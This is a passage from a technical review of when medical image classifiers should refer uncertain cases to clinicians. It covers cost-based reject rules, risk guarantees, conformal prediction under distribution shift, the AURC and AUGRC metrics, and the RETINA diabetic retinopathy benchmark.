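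Without referral, the model would switch from "healthy" to "diseased" at p = 1/21, or about 0.048, where 20p = 1 − p. Both diagnoses have an expected loss of 0.95 at that point, and the better diagnosis has a lower expected loss at every other value of p. If a referral had a loss above 0.95, the model should never refer anyone.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any number of diagnoses and any costs. The model calculates the expected cost of each possible diagnosis and refers the patient if the lowest is higher than the cost of a referral. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the simplest version, in which every error costs 1 and a referral costs c, with c below 0.5. With two diagnoses, the model then refers patients for whom the probability of each diagnosis lies between c and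 1 − c.

Entropy suits this simple version because both are symmetric around a probability of 0.5, but it doesn't suit unequal costs. The table compares Chow's rule, using the costs above, with a rule that refers patients whose entropy exceeds 0.5 nats and diagnoses the rest using a probability threshold of 0.5.

| Probability of disease | Expected cost of "healthy" | Expected cost of "diseased" | Chow's rule | Entropy (nats) | Entropy rule |
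|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.99 | Healthy | 0.056 | Healthy |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.9 | Refer | 0.325 | Healthy |
| 0.40 | 8 | 0.6 | Refer | 0.673 | Refer |
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.3 | Diseased | 0.611 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.1 | Diseased | 0.325 | Diseased |

The entropy rule clears the patient with a 10% chance of disease, at four times the expected loss of a referral. It also refers the patient with a 70% chance, for whom a diagnosis of "diseased" has a lower expected loss. A lower entropy limit would refer the patient at 10%, but also the one at 90%, because their entropies are equal. Lowering the diagnostic cut to 0.048 would help more. The patient at 10% would then be diagnosed as diseased, with an expected loss of 0.9, which is still higher than that of a referral.

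The cost of a referral may depend on whether the patient has the disease. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this case. If referring a diseased patient costs 2, perhaps because treatment starts later, and referring a healthy one still costs 0.5, the model should refer only when the probability of disease is between 0.027 and 0.2.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose an over-confident model gives a probability of 0.02 to patients whose true probability is 0.05. Chow's rule clears them, although clearing them has a true expected cost of 1, twice that of referring them. Such an error is hard to find because even 1,000 patients with a true probability of 0.02 include only about 20 with the disease. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal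 when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. An alternative is to choose the two thresholds directly from the errors on validation data. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), this is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has done better on real data.

### Setting a threshold without stating costs

Few clinics could put a number on each cost. As Franc and colleagues point out, the cost of an error and the cost of a referral may not even have the same unit. In eye screening, the first is lost vision and the second is an ophthalmologist's time. A clinic can avoid the comparison in two ways:

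- It can set a performance target, such as an error rate of at most 5% on the retained cases, and retain as many cases as the target allows.
- It can limit expert time, for example by referring at most 20% of cases, and make the error rate on the rest as low as possible. Chow had already suggested this version in 1957.

Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches, like stated costs, lead to a rule that refers the cases with the highest expected loss. Only the threshold differs. A score therefore doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks cases by expected loss. With two diagnoses, entropy does this if both errors are equally bad. But if a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss peaks at a disease probability of 0.048, whereas entropy peaks at 0.5. A clinic with a fixed number of ophthalmologist appointments would still give them to the wrong patients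 if it ranked by entropy.

A clinic may also want different standards for ruling disease out and ruling it in. It could require that at most 1% of the patients it clears have the disease and that at least 90% of those it diagnoses do. Suppose that, of 1,000 validation photographs, 600 have a probability below 0.05 and five of these show disease (0.8%), while 150 have a probability above 0.7 and 136 of these do (91%). The clinic can then use 0.05 and 0.7 as its thresholds and refer the 250 photographs in between. *MOBA* (2019) describes the general approach, which sets two thresholds based on costs, a cap on referrals or performance constraints. Other systems learn the whole referral rule from data, sometimes including the clinician's past errors.

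### A fixed share of a test set or a fixed threshold for new patients

Benchmark studies usually refer a fixed share of the cases in a finished test set, as Leibig's group did. A clinic can't do this because it has to decide about each patient before it knows later patients' scores. Instead, it sets a threshold using earlier data and applies it to each new patient.

The two procedures give nearly the same result if new patients resemble the earlier ones, but not under a distribution shift. Suppose a threshold refers 200 of 1,000 validation photographs, and the clinic then buys a new camera. If the new photographs are blurry and raise the uncertainty scores, 450 of the next 1,000 may exceed the threshold, more than twice as many as the ophthalmologists expected. If the model is instead wrongly confident about the unfamiliar photographs, perhaps only 80 exceed it, and errors that would once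 have been referred go unchecked. A benchmark that refers 20% of each test set adjusts the threshold to get 200 referrals in both cases, so neither problem appears in the referral rate.

Prevalence alone can change the referral rate too. If a threshold refers 60% of diseased patients and 15% of healthy ones, it refers 16% of all patients at a prevalence of 2%, 24% at 20%, and 33% at 40%.

The clinic could recalculate its threshold from the scores of recent patients without needing their diagnoses. That would stabilise the workload but not the error rate. If the new patients were harder to diagnose, the model would keep some cases that were as uncertain as those it used to refer.

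### What a risk guarantee promises

A threshold that gave a 1% error rate on validation images may give a higher rate on new ones by chance alone. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, devised a procedure that allows for this. It needs a trained network and a set of labelled calibration images that the network hasn't seen:

1. Sort the calibration images by confidence.
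2. Try a threshold, count the errors among the images above it, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from the binomial distribution.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a threshold that retains more images. Otherwise, try one that retains fewer.

With 5,000 images, the search takes 13 steps. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, and the procedure divides it among the steps because each one could give a wrong result by chance. If the calibration images come from a random sample of the patients the model will see, the true error rate on retained cases is below the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

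The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of everyday objects, with a network that was 93.5% accurate and a δ of 0.001. For a target of 1%, the system retained 79% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. For a target of 5%, it retained 96% and misclassified 4.86% of those.

Small calibration sets give weak guarantees even when the model makes no mistakes. If it classifies all m accepted images correctly, the upper bound b on the error rate satisfies (1 − b)^m = δ. With δ = 0.05, a threshold chosen in advance needs 299 accepted images without an error to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. In one test in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the rules accepted 178 calibration images without an error, but the bound was still about 4.8% because the calculation had to allow for choosing among many candidate rules. For a single rule chosen in advance, it would have been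 1.7%.

The images must also be independent, but medical images often come in groups from the same patient or slide. *PathoSafe*, a study of pathogen detection, tested a guarantee on microscope images while treating cells from the same slide as independent. The guarantee held in only 20% of repeated splits of the data.

Even a valid guarantee limits only the average error rate across retained cases. A 1% error rate on 800 retained patients allows eight errors, all of which could be missed disease. A clinic that worries mainly about missed disease should apply the bound to the patients it clears, not to all retained cases.

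#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. The model produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and the method uses calibration images to make the sets large enough to include the correct diagnosis for a chosen percentage of patients, such as 90%. Researchers call this percentage "coverage", but it is called the hit rate here to avoid confusion with the share of cases a referral system retains.

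In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn against accepting sets with one diagnosis and referring the rest, because the guarantee applies to all sets together, not to the sets with one diagnosis alone. With only two possible diagnoses, a model could reach a 90% hit rate by listing both for 90% of patients and giving the other 10% a single, wrong diagnosis, so every case it decided alone would be an error. In practice, sets with one diagnosis are usually more accurate than the rest, but this comes from the underlying confidence score rather than the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover each diagnosis separately. In the paper's test on skin lesions, the overall hit rate was correct, but it was too high for harmless moles and too low for melanoma.

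Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that directly bound the error rate on retained cases. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* combines this approach with conformal prediction. It limits the share of errors among accepted patients, for example to 5%, and gives clinicians a conformal set of possible diagnoses for each referred patient. Because referred patients are harder to diagnose than average, the method calibrates their sets only on earlier cases that it would also have referred.

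#### The assumption that shift breaks

All these guarantees assume that new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Strictly, conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and new cases carries no information. A new hospital or a change in prevalence violates this condition.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. The hit rate met its target at those hospitals but fell below it at two others. It also fell below the target when they resampled the original images to change only the share that contained tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals brought it back to the target.

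Distribution shift can raise or lower the number of referrals. In *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022), prediction sets were larger on mammograms from an outside hospital and missed the correct category more often. A rule that referred every set with more than one category would have produced more referrals and weaker protection. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more dangerous result from kidney disease records. On data from another source, the hit rate fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, so the same rule would have referred almost nobody even though about three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

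*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that if only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration data to match the new mix can restore a guarantee. But reweighting can also reduce the share of cases the system accepts. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a text classifier on requests, some of which fitted none of its categories. When these made up 30% of requests, the precision of the accepted answers fell to 75%. Exact reweighting raised it to 94%, but the system then accepted only 46% of requests.

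A change in the correct answers themselves was worse. In medicine, this would happen if a hospital's graders called a photograph grade 2 when the original graders would have called it grade 1. Reweighting can't help because the inputs look the same as before. When 5% of the correct answers changed, recalibration on fresh labels restored precision but roughly halved the share of accepted requests, and when 10% changed, the recalibrated system accepted no requests.

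Another option is to calibrate a threshold for each known group of cases and use the strictest one everywhere. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tried this on signal data, where a shift between groups had caused a standard guarantee to fail in 11–30% of runs. The strictest threshold cut the failure rate to 0–7%, but in one setting the share of retained cases fell from 62% to 2%, which in a clinic would leave ophthalmologists reading nearly every photograph.

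### The measures

A referral curve shows performance on the retained cases at every referral rate. Many papers plot the same information as a risk–coverage curve, with the error rate on retained cases (the selective risk) against the share of cases retained (the coverage).

An example shows how researchers turn these curves into single numbers. Suppose a model reads five images, and its second and fifth most confident diagnoses are wrong. The table starts with only the most confident diagnosis and adds the others one at a time.

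| Images retained | Diagnosis added | Error rate on retained images | Unreferred errors as a share of all five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average of the third column, which is 0.30. A lower AURC is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the error rate a clinic should expect if it picks its referral rate at random.

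Failure-detection AUROC (AUROC_f) measures only the ranking. AUROC is another name for AUC, but AUROC_f compares the confidence scores of correct and wrong diagnoses instead of the probabilities for diseased and healthy patients. In the example, the correct diagnosis has the higher confidence score in four of the six pairs, so AUROC_f is 0.67.

AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, uses the last column. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, introduced it as the average share of all cases that are wrong and unreferred. Joining the points in the table with straight lines from zero gives an area of 0.16. AUGRC can also be calculated from accuracy (acc) and AUROC_f:

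AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

The two terms come from comparing two random images, one to set the confidence threshold and one to test. AUGRC is the probability that the test image is misdiagnosed and has higher confidence than the threshold image. If the threshold image is diagnosed correctly, a misdiagnosed test image has higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC_f, which gives the first term. If both images are misdiagnosed, each is equally likely to have the higher confidence, which gives the second.

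The formula makes it possible to compare a more accurate model with one that is better at recognising its errors:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| AUROC_f | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| First term | 0.0180 | 0.0158 |
| Second term | 0.0050 | 0.0072 |
| AUGRC | 0.0230 | 0.0230 |

Averaged over all referral rates, about 2.3% of patients get a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks with either model. Without referral, Model A misdiagnoses 10% of patients and Model B misdiagnoses 12%. Since the averages are practically equal, Model B must leave fewer errors unchecked at some higher referral rates. A clinic that can refer only 5% of its patients should therefore compare the models at that rate.

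#### Why AURC lost ground to AUGRC

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both accuracy and ranking. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, argued that AURC combines the two badly.

Their objection concerns the most confident errors. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one more confident than 99% of cases has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much. Under AUGRC, the second error counts only about twice as much as the first.

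AURC penalises confident errors heavily. These errors are the main danger in referral, but the extra weight comes from the part of the curve where the model retains very few cases, and one error among three retained cases is an error rate of 33%. A clinic would not buy a model that decided only 1% of its cases. The most confident errors may also be mistakes in the labels. When Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, AURC gave the better score to the one with lower accuracy and worse ranking, because of a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The same could easily happen with retinal photographs, since graders often disagree.

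Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest on five of the six datasets that Traub's group tested. AUGRC is the better summary for comparing methods in general, but it averages over referral rates that a particular clinic would never use. The group suggests restricting the area to the clinic's relevant range.

### How the measures can mislead

#### Accuracy mixed with ranking

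An ensemble usually has a lower risk–coverage curve than a single network, but this may only be because it makes fewer errors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) therefore preferred AUROC_f in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, because it measures how well the score ranks cases separately from the classifier's accuracy.

Jaeger and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a method that makes the model worse can raise AUROC_f by adding errors that are easy to detect. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 images and has an AUROC_f of 0.80. A change in training then makes it misread ten more images, all with less confidence than any correct diagnosis. If the ranking of the other images stays as good as before, AUROC_f rises to 0.90 although accuracy falls to 0.80. AUGRC rises from 0.023 to 0.036, correctly reflecting the worse performance. Papers should report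 accuracy and AUROC_f beside any combined measure, so that readers can see where an improvement comes from.

#### A different mix of patients among the retained cases

Leibig's group and Band and colleagues, in the RETINA benchmark, both plotted AUC on the retained cases, but each point on such a curve describes a different group of patients. Referral tends to remove images from the grades on either side of the cutoff, which leaves a larger share of comparisons between healthy retinas and advanced disease. These are easier to tell apart, so AUC can rise without any improvement in the model.

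The retained group may also contain very few diseased patients. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show disease and the clinic refers 300, including 150 of the diseased ones. The AUC on the other 700 then depends on only 50 diseased photographs, probably the most obvious ones. A model that called every photograph healthy would be 93% accurate on those 700, compared with 80% on the full 1,000. Readers could detect both problems if studies reported how many diseased patients were in the retained group and how many of them the model missed.

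#### Clinicians' work left out

A system can catch more of its errors by referring more images to clinicians. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, describe a retinal system whose referrals caught 75% of its misclassified cases. They argue that the clinical value of such a percentage is unclear without the number of referrals, the consequences of missed disease and the capacity of specialists at the prevalence where the system will be used. If a model misreads 200 of 10,000 photographs, catching 150 of these errors with 500 referrals is very useful. Catching 150 with 5,000 referrals is much less useful, because referring a random half of the photographs would catch about 100.

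The referral rate also understates the total work. In eye screening, patients diagnosed with referable disease see an ophthalmologist anyway. If the model refers 200 of 1,000 patients as uncertain and diagnoses referable disease in another 150, the ophthalmologists see 350 patients. Referring an uncertain "diseased" reading may therefore add little work, whereas referring an uncertain "healthy" reading adds a patient. Many referral curves also assume that the clinician is always right about the referred cases.

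### Do elaborate scores beat a simple one?

Bernhardt and colleagues made the first broad comparison of confidence scores for medical images, testing nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and the EyePACS retinal photographs. The baseline was the softmax score, the probability that a single network gives to its own diagnosis. The alternatives included MC dropout, SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation and ensembles, as well as methods that measure distances between image features or train a second network to predict errors.

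The researchers used the same network design for all the scores on each dataset and trained every network with dropout, even where the score didn't need it. Earlier comparisons had often used a baseline network trained without dropout, so an apparent benefit of the score could have come from the training. With the training held constant, no method consistently beat the softmax score. Ensembles were more accurate but not consistently better at ranking their errors. An AUROC_f above 0.75 was possible on every dataset, but a threshold that falsely flagged 20% of correct diagnoses still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

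Better calibration didn't guarantee better error detection either, and a simulation in the same paper shows why. Two models made the same diagnoses and ranked them in the same order of confidence, but the second model's confidence values all lay between 0.9 and 1. Its average calibration error was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the first model, yet both had an AUROC_f of 0.82. A clinic that referred the least confident 20% would refer the same patients with either model. If it instead used Chow's rule with equal error costs and a referral cost of 0.2, it would refer every patient whose diagnosis had a confidence below 0.8, so it would refer nobody with the second model.

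The benchmark covered only ordinary test images and a selection of methods available in 2022. Jaeger and colleagues extended the comparison to shifted images, including corrupted photographs and images of new classes, and the softmax score again did best overall. Traub and colleagues later reanalysed an expanded version of that benchmark with AUGRC. In their analysis, MC dropout improved on the softmax score in most settings, though no method was best in every setting.

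*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) helps explain these mixed results. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct over-confidence, adjusts the probabilities but did little to improve the order in which the model accepts cases. Deep ensembles can change that order, so they may improve referral. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the relation between errors and rejections for an ideal system, but a real model that ranks cases poorly falls short of that ideal.

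Shift matters more than most of these differences between methods. Traub's benchmark includes tissue images for cancer detection, with some from a hospital that didn't contribute to the training data. These are the AUGRC values as percentages, so each is the average share of images with an unreferred error:

| Confidence score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.81% | 9.1% |
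| MC dropout, averaged softmax | 0.56% | 9.5% |
| ConfidNet (a second network that predicts errors) | 0.44% | 8.6% |
| Deep Gamblers (a network trained with an option to abstain) | 0.35% | 12.4% |

Deep Gamblers was the best of the four on familiar images but the worst at the new hospital, so a clinic that chose its score from an ordinary test set would have picked the wrong one. These values reflect both lower accuracy and poorer ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also tested tissue images from another hospital and showed that the ranking itself got worse, since the model's curve fell further below the best curve possible at its accuracy.

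## The RETINA benchmark of referral in retinal diagnosis

Band and colleagues built the RETINA benchmark, which first appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, to test whether referral still removes errors when retinal photographs differ from those in training. Its severity shift tests models on more advanced disease than any in the training images, and its country shift tests models trained on American photographs on Indian ones.

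### The 2019 comparison

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) had already compared several Bayesian methods on the same two collections in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. At the time, researchers mostly ranked such methods on the UCI datasets, small tables of numbers with 4 to 16 inputs. Filos and colleagues suspected that these rankings would not hold for large images.

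They trained nine networks per method on EyePACS, each with about 2.5 million weights. MC dropout and the ordinary single network used the same trained weights and differed only in whether dropout stayed on during prediction. Without referral, both had an accuracy of about 84% on the EyePACS test images. With half of the images referred, MC dropout reached 91.3% and the single network 86.1%. Mean-field variational inference, which had ranked well above MC dropout on the UCI datasets, reached only 88.1%.

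These networks did worse on the photographs from India, a collection called APTOS. Without referral, AUC was about 82% on EyePACS and between 74% and 77% on APTOS. But referring half of the APTOS images raised AUC for every method that used an uncertainty score, for example from 74.0% to 79.9% for MC dropout. So in 2019, referral seemed to help even when the photographs came from a different country.

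Band and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, added the severity shift and three more variational methods: radial, rank-1 and function-space inference. They also built an ensemble for each method, so that they didn't have to compare an ensemble of one method with a single network of another. They used ResNet-50, a common network with about ten times as many weights as the earlier one.

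### How the tests work

For the country shift, the networks train on the full EyePACS training set. The in-domain test set has 42,670 photographs from the same collection, and the shifted one has 2,929 from APTOS, which was collected in India. The noise in the APTOS photographs includes blur, dim backgrounds and odd effects around the edge of the retina. They also show more disease. About 41% are at grade 2 or above, compared with 19% in EyePACS, based on the grade shares that Band and colleagues report. The networks only have to decide whether a photograph is at grade 2 or above.

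For each method and each test, the researchers tried at least 32 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate and the dropout rate. They kept the combination with the best AUC on in-domain validation images and trained it six times from different random seeds. A developer who doesn't know what shift to expect would also have to choose settings using in-domain images. Each ensemble consists of three of the six networks, so the ensembles overlap, and the small differences between them probably understate how much a newly trained ensemble would vary.

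As in most benchmark studies, the researchers refer a fixed share of each test set, here the photographs with the highest predictive entropy.

### Severity shift

All 3,524 photographs in this test show severe or proliferative disease, which was absent from the training images. Accuracy therefore equals sensitivity, and every error is a missed case. The last column of the table gives the number of missed cases among the 1,762 photographs left after referring half, calculated from the error rates.

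| Method | Accuracy, no referral | 50% referred | 70% referred | Cases missed after 50% referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 9 |
| Single network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 120 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% | 180 |
| Function-space inference | 68.6% | 88.5% | 99.6% | 203 |
| Mean-field inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% | 234 |
| Rank-1 inference | 67.5% | 82.6% | 92.7% | 307 |
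| Radial inference | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% | 717 |

Accuracy rises with referral for every method. Band and colleagues report that MC dropout reaches 100% accuracy near a referral rate of 50%, nearly 20 percentage points lower than the rate for the single network. Part of this lead comes from better diagnosis, since MC dropout missed far fewer cases before any referral. Its uncertainty also ranked its errors better, as the half of the photographs it retained contained about 2% of its missed cases, compared with 13% for the single network. Unlike in the 2019 study, the two methods didn't share trained weights, so dropout during training may explain some of the difference.

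The other four variational methods all did worse than the single network, both without referral and at 50% referral. Only function-space inference overtook it, at 70% referral. A more elaborate approximation to a Bayesian network therefore did not always improve referral. The exact order in the middle of the table is uncertain, though, because results varied a lot between runs. At 50% referral, the reported margins were ±3.3 points for the single network, ±5.5 for rank-1 inference and ±13.9 for radial inference.

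A test set without healthy eyes is also weak because a network can do well on it by calling too many photographs diseased. One of the benchmark's side experiments gives an example. The researchers subtract the local average colour from each photograph before training, and in this experiment they tried averaging over wider areas. For MC dropout, averaging over the widest area raised accuracy on the severe cases from 86.4% to 93.5% but lowered in-domain accuracy from 90.5% to 76.1%.

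The referral rates in the table also apply only to the severe photographs. Fewer than 5% of EyePACS photographs are grade 3 or 4, so a clinic that set its threshold to refer half of all patients could refer a very different share of the severe ones.

#### Confident false negatives

To see where the dangerous errors occur, Band and colleagues sorted the test photographs by their true grade. For each method and grade, they plotted one histogram of predictive entropy for the correct diagnoses and another for the wrong ones. With a good uncertainty score, the correct diagnoses cluster near zero and the wrong ones have much higher entropy.

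For grades 3 and 4, the single network, rank-1 inference and mean-field inference did not produce this pattern. Many of their wrong diagnoses had an entropy near zero, which means that the networks classified eyes with severe or proliferative disease as healthy with near certainty. A clinic would have to refer nearly everybody to catch these cases. Even if it referred half of the grade 3 and 4 photographs, the single network would still clear about 120 patients who need an examination within three months, and mean-field inference about 234.

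Readers need the accuracy figures to interpret the histograms, because each histogram shows how a method's errors are distributed but not how many there are. A method with very few errors could have an alarming histogram and still be fairly safe.

### Country shift

The next table gives AUC and accuracy for four methods, both as percentages, on the American and the Indian photographs.

| Method and test images | AUC: none referred | 50% | 70% | Accuracy: none referred | 50% | 70% |
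|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, EyePACS | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Single network, APTOS | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| MC dropout, EyePACS | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| MC dropout, APTOS | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Mean-field inference, EyePACS | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Mean-field inference, APTOS | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
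| Deep ensemble, EyePACS | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Deep ensemble, APTOS | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |

On the American photographs, referral improved every figure. On the Indian ones, referral lowered the single network's AUC from 92.2% to 55.4%, close to guessing. MC dropout and the deep ensemble also lost more than 25 points. Of these four methods, only mean-field inference had a higher AUC with referral than without it.

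Referral looks less harmful when measured by accuracy. Only the single network ended with lower accuracy than it started with, and the deep ensemble gained up to five points. AUC on retained cases can fall simply because referral changes which patients remain. In the severity test, for example, the deep ensemble's AUC on in-domain photographs fell from 85.1% to 82.0% at 50% referral, while its accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.3%. Band and colleagues' conclusion from the AUC curves that referral actively harms most models on this dataset is therefore too strong if the aim is to reduce the share of wrong diagnoses.

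From the accuracy figures, we can calculate what share of a method's errors are among its most confident 30% of diagnoses. If uncertainty were unrelated to errors, the share would be 30%. For the single network it is about 9% on the American photographs and 32% on the Indian ones, so its uncertainty score was no better than chance at identifying errors on the Indian photographs. The shares on the Indian photographs are 27% for MC dropout, 24% for the deep ensemble and 14% for mean-field inference.

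The single network's results at 70% referral also suggest that most of its remaining errors are missed disease. About 879 photographs are left, and the network misreads about 128 of them. If it had confidently identified a few hundred diseased eyes among them, its AUC would be far above 55%. An accuracy of 85% with an AUC near 50% would fit a network that gave nearly all the retained photographs the same diagnosis. That diagnosis was probably "healthy", because most APTOS photographs are below the cutoff.

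#### Why AUC without referral gave no warning

Before referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs (APTOS) than on the American ones (EyePACS). On EyePACS, only MC dropout and its ensemble met the NHS standard that Leibig's group had used, but nearly every method exceeded it on APTOS. A hospital in India that checked only these measures would have concluded that the models worked better there than in the United States.

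A network can have this problem despite a high AUC, because AUC depends on how the network ranks all the images, while referral depends on its most extreme probabilities. Suppose a network gives 90 of 100 diseased photographs a higher probability of disease than any healthy photograph, and gives the other 10 a probability near zero, lower than any healthy one. Its AUC is 90%. But those 10 are its most confident "healthy" diagnoses, so a system that refers the most uncertain cases first would leave them until last.

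To check whether the larger share of diseased patients explained the results, Band and colleagues resampled the APTOS photographs so that each grade was as common as in EyePACS. AUC without referral rose further. Referral worked slightly better than before, but still much worse than on the American photographs. The mix of grades therefore isn't the main cause, which leaves other differences, such as the cameras and the patients, as possible explanations.

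Calibration error also did not indicate whether referral worked. It rose from 0.10 to 0.13 for the single network, where referral failed, and from 0.11 to 0.13 for mean-field inference, where referral worked.

Combining the two groups would also have hidden the problem. Averaged over all referral rates, the single network's accuracy on retained cases was 94.9% on EyePACS and 87.3% on APTOS. On the two test sets combined it was 94.0%, because only 6% of the photographs came from APTOS. A screening service that introduced a new camera at a few sites could easily miss such a failure if it monitored only its overall results.

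#### Why no method won everywhere

MC dropout did best on familiar photographs and on severe disease, and an ensemble of MC dropout networks did even better on familiar photographs. On the Indian photographs, however, the ensemble's AUC was only 62.3% at 70% referral. Mean-field inference ranked near the bottom on familiar photographs and missed many severe cases with high confidence, but it was the best single model when referring Indian photographs.

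The difference between the two shifts may explain some of this. Severe disease shares many signs with moderate disease, so a network that recognises the moderate form well has an advantage. A different camera changes healthy and diseased photographs alike, so skill on American photographs is less useful. The researchers had also selected every model by its in-domain AUC, which doesn't measure how the model behaves on other data.

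The success of mean-field inference on APTOS depended on the details of the study. Jaskari and colleagues also trained networks on EyePACS and tested them on APTOS, with a different result:

| AUC on APTOS, none referred → 50% referred | Filos and colleagues | Band and colleagues | Jaskari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 73.8 → 76.3 | 92.2 → 80.1 | 95.5 → 88.8 |
| MC dropout | 74.0 → 79.9 | 94.0 → 87.4 | 95.2 → 86.2 |
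| Mean-field inference | 74.5 → 77.8 | 91.4 → 93.8 | 95.6 → 85.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 76.2 → 80.8 | 94.2 → 91.2 | 95.3 → 88.9 |

Mean-field inference gained the least of the three Bayesian methods in the first study, was the only one of the four methods to improve in the second, and lost the most in the third. Its RETINA results are too inconsistent to justify choosing it for a clinic. Both later studies show that accurate networks can lose AUC on APTOS when the most uncertain cases are removed. The networks in the 2019 study were much weaker, which left more room for improvement.

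The third study also shows that the failure has limits. At a 30% referral rate, which is closer to what a clinic could handle, its EyePACS-trained networks lost only about two to four points of AUC on APTOS. On photographs from France and from a Finnish hospital, the same networks improved with referral. A developer therefore can't tell from a change of country alone whether referral will fail.

How the photographs are prepared can matter as much as the choice of method. When Band and colleagues moderately widened the area over which they averaged the colour, the deep ensemble's AUC on APTOS at 70% referral rose from 67.4% to 82.2%. Without referral, the AUC stayed at about 94%, so the usual test would not have shown which preparation was better.

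### Tuning with and without shifted images

A hospital that plans to use a foreign model may be able to label a few hundred of its own photographs first. Band and colleagues simulated this with 733 APTOS photographs that were not in the test set. They used these photographs only to choose among training settings, together with the EyePACS validation images. Because the EyePACS set was about 15 times larger, they repeated the APTOS photographs until both sets had equal weight. They chose the settings with the highest accuracy on retained cases, averaged over all referral rates.

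The table gives that same average on the APTOS test photographs under both ways of tuning.

| Method | Tuned on EyePACS only | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| MC dropout | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Function-space inference | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| Radial inference | 81.9% | 92.7% |
| Mean-field inference | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| Rank-1 inference | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 90.7% |

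Only four of these seven methods improved, although Band and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. The large gain for radial inference came mostly from correcting a bad choice of settings. Radial inference had an in-domain accuracy of 74.2% when tuned on EyePACS alone, less than the 81% it could have reached by calling every photograph healthy. After the new tuning, an ensemble of radial networks went from the worst average on APTOS to the best, at 94.6%.

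It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the Indian photographs, because the tuning criterion changed at the same time, from AUC without referral to accuracy with referral. A third version, tuned for referral on EyePACS alone, would have separated the two effects.

Tuning the single network in the same way for the severity shift, using some severe cases, raised its accuracy on severe disease from 74.4% to 81.5% before any referral. For mean-field inference, accuracy on severe disease rose from 71.5% to 79.8%, but in-domain accuracy fell from 87.8% to 83.7%. MC dropout, which was already the best, gained only about one percentage point.

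These results make it hard to compare studies that don't report whether they tuned their methods on a sample of the shifted images, because doing so makes the test easier.

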